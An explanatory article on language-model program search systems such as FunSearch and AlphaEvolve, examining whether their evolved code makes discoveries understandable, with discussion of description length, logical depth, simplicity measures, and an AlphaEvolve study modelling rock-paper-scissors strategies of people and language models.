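# Program search with language models and whether it makes machine discoveries understandable

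## How language models search over programs

Program search looks for a good solution to a problem by generating and scoring programs that produce solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Suppose the task is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no closed loops of three or four links. An ordinary computer search starts from a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps the changes that help. A program search edits a short Python program that builds a network, and scores each version by the network it builds. This example comes from *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a report on 67 mathematical problems.

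The idea of evolving programs is decades old, but older systems edited code at random, using operations that people had to design for each kind of problem. A large language model trained on a great deal of human code can propose edits that at least look like something a programmer would try. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced one such system, FunSearch, which improved on the best known results for open mathematical problems. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025 and is now a Google Cloud product. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists FunSearch as "legacy".

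The developers of both systems think that returning code has another advantage, which is that people can read it and so understand what the machine found. The search method determines how much code there is to read and who wrote it.

### One cycle of FunSearch

FunSearch needs a problem whose answers are hard to find and easy to check, such as the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of three in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given *n*. A computer can check a proposed cap set quickly, but mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to *n* = 6.

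Before the search begins, people write an evaluator, a skeleton, and a first version of a priority function. The evaluator runs each candidate program and scores it. For cap sets, it checks that the set obeys the rule and returns the set's size. The skeleton is the part of the program that stays fixed while a marked function inside it evolves. The cap set skeleton is a greedy procedure that sorts all the vectors by a priority score, goes down the list, and adds every vector that does not break the rule. The priority function computes these scores and is the only part that the language model rewrites. Its first version can be trivial. For cap sets, it returned 0.0 for every vector.

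FunSearch stores its programs in ten separate subpopulations, or islands. A cycle starts with a random choice of island and then of two programs from it. Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and the chance of drawing from cluster *i*, with overall score $s_i$, is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. It starts at 0.1, falls steadily toward zero as programs are added to the island, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs, so the search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on the highest-scoring programs. Within the chosen cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be selected.

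The prompt is an unfinished Python file containing the two programs. The lower-scoring one appears first as `priority_v0`, and the better one follows as `priority_v1`, with a comment describing it as an improved version of the first. The file ends with the header of `priority_v2` and a matching comment, and the language model writes the body. The prompt doesn't include the evaluator, the greedy procedure or any scores. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore think that the model makes little use of the problem's context, and describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. They used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without extra training, and took four completions from each prompt.

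The evaluator then runs each new function inside the skeleton for the chosen values of *n*. It discards any program that crashes, returns an invalid set, or exceeds its limits (30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory by default). Each remaining program joins the island its two parents came from. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all programs on the five islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each island from the top program of a randomly chosen surviving island. Keeping the islands apart stops one early success from taking over the search, and the resets free up computing time from islands that have stopped improving.

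A run takes on the order of a million model samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that repeating one of their experiments, with two million samples from the open model StarCoder, would cost $800 to $1,400.

They also removed the components one at a time, on a related problem where the largest possible score is known. The full system reached that score in two of five runs. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it did so once. Without the skeleton, without evolution, or with a single island, it never did. Five runs is a small sample, but removing the skeleton or evolution also greatly lowered the average score. The skeleton also makes FunSearch results easier to read, because each result is a short function inside a procedure that a person designed and already understood.

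People want different things from the program depending on the problem. In the cap set problem, they want a construction, an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. Once the evaluator has checked the set, the bound holds whether or not anybody understands the code. FunSearch's other main problem was online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. There, people want the evolved function itself, which is a heuristic, a rule that usually gives good answers without guaranteeing the best one. Understanding the code matters more in this case because users will run it on items that no evaluator has seen.

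### What changed with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop of prompting, scoring and storing, but expands nearly every part of it. The comparison below follows the white paper that introduced the system, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
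| Model samples per run | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | State of the art; stronger ones help |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs plus extensive context and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The user marks the blocks of a file that may change, and the rest of the code serves as the skeleton. The prompt shows several earlier programs with their scores, and the user can add equations, instructions or whole research papers. In the original version, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. For longer programs, the models reply with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement.

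Users also decide what kind of program to evolve. The program can produce a construction directly, as FunSearch's programs did, or search for one within a time limit, which Georgiev and colleagues call search mode. Setting up the task well can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes domain experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

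The larger scale can make the result both harder and easier to understand. There can be ten times as much code, and more of it may come from the model, but the model now comments its own code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had to add comments by hand to the bin-packing heuristic they printed, whereas the AlphaEvolve code that Novikov and colleagues reproduce already has them. One explains that some noise was added to help exploration. Such comments describe what a line is for, but they don't show whether it helps.

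### The claim about interpretability

Romera-Paredes and colleagues make the original claim cautiously. They write that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers".

That is an easy standard to meet, because one of the lists has more than 200,000 vectors and almost any program is easier to take in than that. A reader could be baffled by twenty lines of Python and still agree with the claim. The words "tend to" also allow for exceptions, and a similar sentence elsewhere in the paper is limited to structured problems. As support, the researchers describe a case from their own work in which they read a program, noticed a symmetry, and used it to get better results. It is a good example of what can happen when experts study a program closely, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

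In *FunSearch*, Google DeepMind's announcement on the day the paper appeared, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote that the system "isn't a black box" and favours "human-interpretable programs". They compared its output to the way scientists show their working. The comparison is loose, because a program that builds a cap set shows how to build it but need not show why the set obeys the rule or why it is so large. A mathematician showing their working would be expected to explain both. The announcement also quotes Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician and co-author of the paper, as saying of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something". Ellenberg is well placed to judge, so his remark is some evidence of what an expert gets from studying them.

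Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the newer system, describes an evolved heuristic that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. It credits human-readable code with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". Predictability is a much stronger property than readability, since code can be easier to read than a list of numbers and still be hard to predict. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge a "potential loss of interpretability" in search mode.

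### Readable, predictable, explained

Much of the trouble comes from the word "interpretable", which covers at least three different things.

A program is *readable* if a programmer can follow what each line does. This is roughly what the original claim amounts to.

A program is *predictable* if a person can tell from the code alone what it will do and how well it will perform. Machine learning researchers have used a similar idea to make interpretability measurable. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In a small pilot study, they asked three people to assign new images to groups, and recorded how often the participants were right and how long they took. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) applies the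 same principle to image classifiers. Participants study examples of a classifier's decisions, with explanations, and then try to predict its decisions on new images.

A program is *explained* if a person knows why it works and when it will fail, and can reuse the idea without the code. Being able to predict its behaviour is not enough, since people can learn to predict a machine from patterns in what it has done before, without knowing why it works.

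A function of three lines is enough to pull the grades apart. This one is a made-up illustration, not an evolved program, but it would fit the cap set skeleton:

```python
def priority(el, n):
    zeros = el.count(0)
    return -zeros
```

The program is easy to read. It counts the zeros in a vector and returns the negative of that count, so vectors without zeros come first.

The three lines do not show how large the resulting cap set will be. Someone who works through the greedy procedure by hand gets 4 vectors for *n* = 2 and 8 for *n* = 3, and might correctly guess that the size is always $2^n$. That person can then predict a set of 256 for *n* = 8, half the size of the best one FunSearch found, without knowing why the size doubles each time *n* increases by 1.

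Vectors without zeros contain only 1s and 2s, and three such digits add up to a multiple of three only if they are all the same. Three distinct vectors that broke the rule would have to agree in every position, which is impossible, so the set can include all $2^n$ of them. No vector with a zero can then be added, because it would break the rule together with two vectors already in the set, one with 1s in place of its zeros and one with 2s. A reader who follows this argument knows that the function is as good as possible for *n* = 2 and falls short at *n* = 3, where the largest cap set has 9 vectors. The reader can also use the idea without the code, and with any two of the three digits.

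The starting function in the real experiment, which returned 0.0 for every vector, is even easier to read but arguably harder to predict. Every vector ties, so the result depends on the order in which the skeleton lists them. If that is ordinary counting order, the published skeleton works through the tied vectors from last to first and ends up with the same $2^n$ vectors. A reader couldn't learn this from the function alone, because the code around it entirely determines the result.

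## Why short programs should describe structured solutions

Romera-Paredes and colleagues give a theoretical reason for searching among programs. They hypothesize that most problems people care about have structure, and that a program can usually describe a structured solution more concisely than a list can. If so, a search that favours short programs should lead toward solutions with a pattern, and someone who reads the program may see the pattern. The hypothesis rests on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

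### Description length

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print any number of them. For a string of coin tosses, there is usually nothing better than a program that contains the whole string and prints it.

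The measure seems to depend on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose the shortest Java program for $x$ is 1,000 bits long. A program in the older language LISP can also print $x$ if it consists of a Java translator followed by those 1,000 bits. The LISP description is therefore longer by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every $x$. The argument also works in reverse, so for any two general-purpose languages

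$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

where $C$ depends on the languages and not on $x$.

Few strings can be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, and each prints at most one string. So of the $2^n$ strings with $n$ bits, fewer than $2^{n-k}$ have a description shorter than $n-k$ bits, which is a fraction below $2^{-k}$. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. When somebody finds a program far shorter than the object it prints, the object almost certainly has some regularity, because such a short program is very unlikely to exist by luck.

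Ray Solomonoff had the idea before Andrey Kolmogorov did, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, and wanted it for prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the programs that produce it. His *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), largely based on a workshop talk from 1984, explains this with a computer that runs random coin tosses as its program. The probability that the output begins with $x$ is

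$$P(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum covers the programs $p$ that produce $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs count most. To predict the next bit of a sequence, one compares the probabilities of the two possible continuations.

If a program of $b$ bits describes the process that generates the data, the squared errors of the method's predictions have an expected total below $b \ln\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.35b$, however long the sequence runs. Favouring short programs therefore guarantees a small expected error when the process is simple, but the guarantee weakens as the process gets more complicated and $b$ grows.

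### Program space as a prior for structure

Romera-Paredes and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with a set called $A(24,17)$, a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, which FunSearch found after people had built a symmetry into the skeleton. It contains 237,984 vectors of 24 digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A three-valued digit carries $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, so writing the set out plainly takes

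$$237{,}984 \times 24 \times 1.585 \approx 9 \text{ million bits.}$$

They write that the program "consists only of a few lines of code". The evolved priority function has 18 lines and roughly 600 characters, or about 5,000 bits at eight bits per character. It cannot build the set without the skeleton, which has around 4,000 characters, so the complete program is about 37,000 bits long. That is still only about 1/250 the length of the list, and by the counting argument, almost no list that long has such a short description.

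However, little of the compression comes from the evolved function. Inside the same skeleton, the trivial starting function also produces a set that obeys the rules, and it uses even less code. The rules alone shorten the list considerably. Every vector must have exactly 17 nonzero digits, and no two vectors may have their zeros in the same places, so a listing that uses these rules needs only about 4.4 million bits. Evolution contributed a function that gets more vectors into the set, which the compression ratio doesn't measure.

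A better test is whether searching among programs finds large solutions that other methods miss. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a standard tool for finding values that satisfy many logical constraints. Both looked for sets of the same kind as $A(24,17)$, but of the largest size the rules could allow. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each. The solver succeeded with vectors of 9 digits and failed at 10, but it reached 11 with extra constraints that a mathematician had worked out by hand. FunSearch reached 12 without these constraints and failed at 15. This fits the hypothesis, but FunSearch also had a greedy skeleton and a language model, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of searching among programs.

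Georgiev and colleagues make the argument in terms of the landscape that a search has to cross. Their example is the 50-point network from the previous section, and the best solution is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which has 175 links. A well-known recipe builds it from five pentagons (P) and five five-pointed stars (Q):

```python
edges = []
for a in range(5):
    for j in range(5):
        edges.append((("P", a, j), ("P", a, (j + 1) % 5)))
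        edges.append((("Q", a, j), ("Q", a, (j + 2) % 5)))
        for b in range(5):
            edges.append((("P", a, j), ("Q", b, (a * b + j) % 5)))
```

A search that changes one link at a time can easily get stuck in a suboptimal network that no single change improves. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that there are countless such "ugly" networks and that many may not correspond to any simple program, so a search among simple programs would rarely land on them. The counting argument makes this plausible, because if the ugly networks far outnumber the short programs, most of them cannot have a short program. But an elegant network may have many natural programs, so the search can reach it in several ways. Solomonoff's sum also gives extra weight to objects that many programs produce.

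FunSearch's results on the 12-digit problem provide some direct evidence of a bias toward structure. In five runs, it found a set of the largest possible size three times, and all three sets were symmetric. Romera-Paredes and colleagues calculate that fewer than 1% of such sets are symmetric. If the search had picked among them at random, the chance of getting three symmetric ones would be below one in a million. Three successes are enough to show a bias, but not to tell whether it comes from the short programs, the greedy skeleton or the language model.

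### Problems with measuring length

The constant $C$ matters a lot for small objects. A plain listing of a 50-point network takes 1,225 bits, one for each pair of points. The seven-line program above has about 260 characters, or more than 2,000 bits, so it is longer than the list it replaces. A programmer could shorten it to under 1,225 bits with one-letter names and other tricks, but it would be much harder to read. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the theory is meaningful only for strings of increasing length, and that a single value of $K$ is "not very meaningful". Evolved priority functions are often only a few hundred characters long, so which of two functions is shorter can depend on what Python and its libraries provide.

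No one can compute the true description length either. If a program could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose description length exceeds a million bits. But that longer program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, people know only the shortest program found so far. As Solomonoff put it, however long we have looked for a regularity, we might still find one in another ten minutes. Failure to find short code for a solution is therefore only weak evidence that the solution has no structure.

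The language model also biases the search toward code that looks like what people write, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention alongside brevity. In one experiment, they replaced the language model with random edits to the code and generated more than 50 million programs for the 15-digit problem, where the largest possible set has 3,003 vectors. Every run stalled at least 240 vectors short. With the language model, two runs in five found the full set after generating about two million programs. Searching among programs helped the random version do better than the researchers expected, but closing the remaining gap took familiarity with human code.

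Code that looks human-written isn't always the shortest. For the 12-digit problem, the researchers took a successful function and evolved it further with a score meant to make it easier to interpret. They found that the new version shows more clearly which digits the function treats together, but it is about twice as long, so anyone choosing strictly by length would have kept the original.

### Short programs that explain nothing

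There is a more basic difficulty, which a program for the cap set problem shows:

```python
def solve(n):
    vectors = list(product((0, 1, 2), repeat=n))
    for size in range(len(vectors), 0, -1):
        for candidate in combinations(vectors, size):
            if is_cap_set(candidate):
                return candidate
```

A brute-force program for finding the largest cap set tries every possible set, largest first, and returns the first one that is a cap set. The program is readable, correct for every *n*, and shorter than the function behind FunSearch's record cap set, but someone who reads it learns nothing about what a large cap set looks like.

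The same trick works for any problem with a finite list of candidates and a short evaluator. The best solution always has a short description, "try everything and return the best", whether or not it has any pattern that a person could recognise. Georgiev and colleagues allow that some optimal solutions may have no simple description, "even by a program", but this can only be true if the program must finish in a reasonable time. For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, so trying everything means checking $2^{6561}$ sets, a number with almost 2,000 digits.

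FunSearch's 30-second limit rules this program out, so the search favours programs that are both short and fast. Solomonoff describes a way to trade length against speed, adapted from Leonid Levin's method. Each candidate has a probability $p$ of being the solution and takes a time $t$ to test, and the search tries candidates roughly in order of increasing $t/p$. It finds a solution in a total time of less than $2t/p$. A slow candidate is worth testing early only if it is very likely to be right. Even so, evolved search programs do a lot of blind searching within the 30-second limit.

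The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure that takes running time into account, which he calls logical depth. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, again imagines a computer running random programs. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it prints $x$ and stops, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. The object $x$ is $t$-deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

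A string $x$ is deep when fast programs account for only a tiny share of the ways to produce it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the quickest way to produce it is to copy it out, and no slower program is much shorter. The second million digits of π may be deep, because the known short programs for them take a long time to run.

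In the blog post *How Deep Is Your Coloring* (2012), the computer scientist K. W. Regan describes solutions to puzzles that are easy to state but hard to solve as another likely source of deep objects. His example is a colouring of a 17-by-17 grid in which no rectangle has four corners of the same colour. Finding one had long been an open problem. Record cap sets could well be another example.

*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) explains Bennett's "slow growth law", which states that a fast deterministic computation cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. If the best cap set for some *n* is deep, then any program that builds it in seconds must also be deep. Its constants and conditions would hold the results of a long computation, perhaps the evolutionary search, and a reader would have no quick way to work out where they came from. If the set is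 shallow, it has a program that is both short and fast, as the hypothesis requires. However, nobody can prove that an object is shallow, and proving that one is deep can take exponential effort.

Bennett compares the programs that produce an object to rival explanations of it, and treats every unnecessary bit as an ad hoc assumption. A program that tries every possibility does very well by that standard, because it contains almost no assumptions. But it explains only how the object could have come about. A mathematician also wants to know why no larger set exists, or why this set obeys the rule, and a short running time doesn't explain those things either.

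### Language models as priors over programs

Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything like Solomonoff's preference for short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a model to predict text amounts to an implicit search for the shortest programs that generate the text. Its main theorem defines an approximate prior by summing over a restricted set of programs, and shows that this prior never exceeds Solomonoff's. This bound follows from leaving programs out of the sum, and doesn't by itself show that the two priors are close. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite. Compression in Claude Shannon's sense relies on how often patterns occur, so a model could be good at it and still miss a short rule whose output looks random.

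*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests what a language model contributes when it proposes programs. In theory, a learner that picks the best of all programs up to a certain length needs few examples, because the number required grows only in proportion to the length. But trying them all is impractical, since there are about $10^{21}$ strings of just ten ASCII characters. If a language model proposes a good program with probability $p$, the search needs only around $1/p$ attempts.

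The researchers gave models 100 labelled examples of a hidden yes-or-no rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime. Each model wrote up to five Python programs, and the researchers kept the one that made the fewest mistakes on another 100 examples. GPT-5-Thinking, with access to tools, scored 100% on new cases for ten of the thirteen rules. Conventional learning methods, including neural networks trained on the same examples, mostly scored close to chance. To succeed in so few attempts, GPT-5-Thinking must have put a lot of probability on the right programs.

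Results on two of the other rules suggest that it was not simply favouring short ones. One rule was whether a number would be prime after adding 47. Adding 47 makes the program only a few characters longer, but GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy fell to 80.6%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100% to 68.1%. Part of the drop may be because 47 is hard to guess in five attempts. The last rule used SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. A Python programmer can call it in one line, so the rule has a very short program, but no method did much better than chance. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" when it has a short program that is computationally hard to work out from the object. A search is very unlikely to find that program.

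## Steering the search toward short and simple code

An evaluator that measures only performance gives a ten-line function and a hundred-line function the same score if both build the same cap set. Developers who want the search to favour the simpler one have to build in that preference. They can sample short programs more often, restrict what a program may contain, protect simple programs in an archive, or make simplicity part of the score.

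### Sampling shorter programs more often

FunSearch compares lengths only within a cluster, where all programs have identical scores. Once it has drawn a cluster, it gives each program of $L_i$ characters the weight

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} + 10^{-6}}\right)$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster. For a cluster with one program of 200 characters and one of 400, the weights are $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so the search picks the shorter program 62% of the time.

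DeepMind's released code uses this rule, and the same lines appear in DeepMind's *CodePDE / program_database.py* (2023), a copy that another project adapted. The formula in the paper and the pseudocode in its supplement both contain a slip. Romera-Paredes and colleagues define length as a negative number, which makes the denominator negative too. Taken literally, with lengths of −200 and −400, their formula would pick the shorter program only 27% of the time.

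Even in the correct version, the preference is weak. The exponent always lies between 0 and −1, so the shortest program in a cluster is never more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be drawn as the longest. Long programs can also outnumber short ones. If the cluster holds one program of 200 characters and nine of 400, the short one is drawn about 15% of the time, compared with 10% if length made no difference. In Solomonoff's sum, 200 extra characters at eight bits each would divide a program's weight by $2^{1600}$. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say only that FunSearch looks for solutions of low description length "in a loose sense", and this rule favors them only very loosely. Their experiments with parts of the system removed didn't include a version without the length rule, so it's hard to say how much the rule contributes.

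The rule also never accepts a lower score for the sake of shorter code. If the score is the size of the cap set, then even at the highest temperature, 0.1, a cluster is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn as one whose set is a single vector smaller. A program that finds one vector fewer therefore has almost no chance of appearing in a prompt, even if it is half as long. FunSearch also ignores length when it restarts an island, and copies the oldest program if several tie for the top score.

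Ties become rarer as the number of test inputs grows. One set of bin-packing experiments used 20 training instances. If each counts as a separate input, two heuristics must use the same number of bins on all 20 before FunSearch compares their lengths. A much shorter heuristic that uses one extra bin on one instance goes into a different cluster.

Counting characters also has the side effect of penalising comments and descriptive variable names, because both make a program longer. Between two copies of the same function, the rule slightly favours the one with no comments and one-letter names.

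### Restricting what the program can contain

The skeleton probably does more than the sampling rule to keep FunSearch's evolved code short, because the language model writes only the priority function. In the experiment without a skeleton, the model had to write code that ordered all the candidate vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that a skeleton saves the model from rewriting familiar code, which would give it more chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole program.

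They acknowledge that a skeleton may also rule out good programs. For example, changing the priority function cannot replace the greedy procedure with a better one. A skeleton also shortens only the part that evolves. To understand the whole program, a reader must still understand the human-written part, which for the largest set in the previous section was several times longer than the evolved function.

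A stricter approach is to limit the program's size and the operations it can use. Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, tried this on the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities such as an object's position and speed from noisy measurements. One of their searches represented each program as a graph of limited size, built only from addition, assignment, matrix multiplication and matrix inversion, and changed the graphs at random. A second search, modelled on FunSearch, let a language model write functions freely.

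The test data met the conditions under which the Kalman filter is the best possible estimator, and its mean squared error was 0.9951. When the task was to find the whole filter, the restricted search reached 0.9952. The language model's best program had an error of 1.97, worse than the 1.21 from graphs assembled at random. The comparison is uneven, since the researchers ran the restricted search fifteen times and the language model only twice. But it shows that a hard limit on complexity need not reduce accuracy if a good solution fits within the limit, as the Kalman filter did here because the four operations are enough to write it. On an open problem, nobody knows in advance which operations the solution needs, and Saketos and colleagues warn that a poor choice can make the results much worse.

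### Archives and second objectives

MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary computation, sorts candidates into cells according to chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell. Suppose the feature is length, with one cell for programs under 300 characters and another for those between 300 and 600. A 250-character program that builds a cap set of 480 vectors would keep its place even after a 500-character program reached 512, because the two are in different cells. The search could keep using the short program as a starting point. FunSearch also keeps such a program until the program's island is next reset, but hardly ever picks it as a starting point.

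OpenEvolve, an open-source program search system, uses MAP-Elites to keep an archive of programs that score well and differ from one another. Such an archive favours simplicity only if one of its features measures it, and even then it only keeps simple programs from being discarded. Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) used OpenEvolve in *InferenceEvolve* to evolve methods for estimating the effect of a treatment, such as job training, from data. They kept the default settings, including an archive of 25 programs, and chose the program with the best score at the end. A short program may have been an ancestor of the winner, but simplicity did not count in the final choice.

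Another option is to score simplicity directly. FunSearch's developers did this once, in the experiment from the previous section where they evolved a successful function further to make it easier to interpret. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the score

$$s(A) = |A| - 10^{-6}\, r(A)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of vectors in the set $A$. The second term counts the vectors that were left out of the set even though they had a higher priority than some vector in it. The skeleton must have rejected these because they broke the rules. If $r(A)$ is zero, the set consists simply of the vectors with the highest priorities, and a reader can work out its contents without following the greedy procedure. This makes the score a rough measure of how predictable the function is, and it has little to do with length, which may explain why the function came out about twice as long.

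The weight is so small that the second term only breaks ties. There are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ vectors of 12 digits, so the penalty is always below 0.54, less than the value of one vector. With a larger weight, the search would start to trade vectors for clarity, and someone would have to decide how many vectors a clearer function is worth.

A search can postpone that decision by keeping the scores for accuracy and simplicity separate. It then collects the programs on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other program beats on one score without doing worse on the other. People can choose afterwards from a range that runs from simple but crude programs to accurate but complicated ones. This still requires a numerical measure of simplicity, and one candidate is an old measure from software engineering.

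### Halstead effort

Halstead effort is meant to estimate how much time a programmer needs to understand and write a piece of code. It depends only on counts of operators, such as `+` and `=`, and operands, such as variables and numbers. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the total numbers of operators and operands, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ the numbers of different ones. The volume $V$, difficulty $D$ and effort $E$ are

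$$V = (N_1 + N_2)\log_2(\eta_1 + \eta_2), \qquad D = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}, \qquad E = D \times V$$

The line `y = x + x + x` has three operators, two of them distinct, and four operands, two of them distinct. Its volume is $7 \log_2 4 = 14$, its difficulty is $1 \times 2 = 2$, and its effort is 28. The table compares this line with two other ways to compute the same thing.

| Code | Operators (different) | Operands (different) | Effort |
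|---|---|---|---|
| `y = x + x + x` | 3 (2) | 4 (2) | 28.0 |
| `y = 3 * x` | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 11.6 |
| `double = x + x` followed by `y = double + x` | 4 (2) | 6 (3) | 46.4 |

The measure sensibly assigns less effort to `3 * x` than to repeated addition. Long names and comments don't raise the effort, as they would raise a character count, but splitting a calculation into named steps does, even though programmers often do this to make code clearer. The measure also doesn't account for meaning, so `y = 3 * x` and `y = 3 ** x` have the same effort, although the second is an exponential.

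### Evolved programs as models of behaviour

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors and are simple enough to suggest how the player chooses it. To favour simple programs, the study added Halstead effort, a measure of code complexity, as a second objective. It built on work from 2025 in which Castro and colleagues used FunSearch to write models of human and animal behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, that earlier work selected programs mainly for how well they predicted behaviour. In a similar project, Rmus and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that penalises a model for each parameter fitted to the data. This criterion would not have favoured simpler code in the rock-paper-scissors study,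 because every program had the same number of fitted parameters, however long or complex it was.

#### The games

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against simple computer opponents. A game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven of the fifteen opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own previous one. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and chose moves to beat them. A player could exploit any of the fifteen by working out its pattern.

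Wang and colleagues had four language models play under similar conditions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. Each played 20 games against every opponent, or 90,000 rounds in total, and saw the full history of the game before each move.

The first three models won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate against the fixed-rule opponents. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on, possibly because it couldn't make good use of a long history.

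#### Fitting and choosing the programs

AlphaEvolve then evolved separate programs for people and for each model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the code. After each round, each program receives the player's move, the opponent's move and the payoff, updates its memory, and outputs a probability for each possible next move. Each program has up to ten adjustable numbers, which a standard optimisation method fits to the data. The starting program gave all three moves the same probability.

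The search used half the games, and the researchers evaluated the results on the other half. Their measure of fit, normalized likelihood, is roughly the probability that a program gives to the player's actual move. Random guessing scores 1/3. The program they eventually chose for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so the player's moves were far from random but still hard to predict.

The best evolved programs predicted the moves of all five kinds of player significantly better than an established type of model from behavioural game theory, which the researchers had extended to learn separately for each combination of moves in the last two rounds. The programs were about as good as recurrent neural networks at predicting people and GPT OSS 120B, and better at predicting the other three. The networks were small, with at most 16 units per layer, so larger ones might have done better. The researchers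 also used the evaluation games to pick the best of three runs for every method, which makes all the scores slightly optimistic.

Many programs had nearly the same fit but very different complexity. The researchers therefore took the simplest program on the Pareto frontier whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best:

$$\text{choose the lowest effort subject to } \ell(\phi) > \ell_{\max} - 0.005$$

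where $\ell(\phi)$ is the likelihood of program $\phi$ on the evaluation games. FunSearch's length rule cannot make this kind of trade. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.005 is about 1% of the score, a small price for simpler code. The cut-off itself is a judgement, and a stricter or looser one could select a program with different contents.

#### What the programs suggest

All five chosen programs combine two familiar ideas. They keep a table of how well each move has done, usually given both players' previous moves, and they track what the opponent tends to do. They differ mainly in how they track the opponent. The program for people stores three numbers, which count how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models store nine, which count how often each move has followed each possible previous move. The program for GPT 5.1 stores 27, because it looks at the opponent's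 last two moves. Wang and colleagues infer that the stronger models win more because they keep a more detailed model of the opponent.

They treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, and "do not claim that the programs provide ground-truth, mechanistic accounts" of how the players decide. They suggest looking inside the language models for the same mechanisms. They also note that the program fitted to human players describes average behaviour, so an expert might track opponents in more detail.

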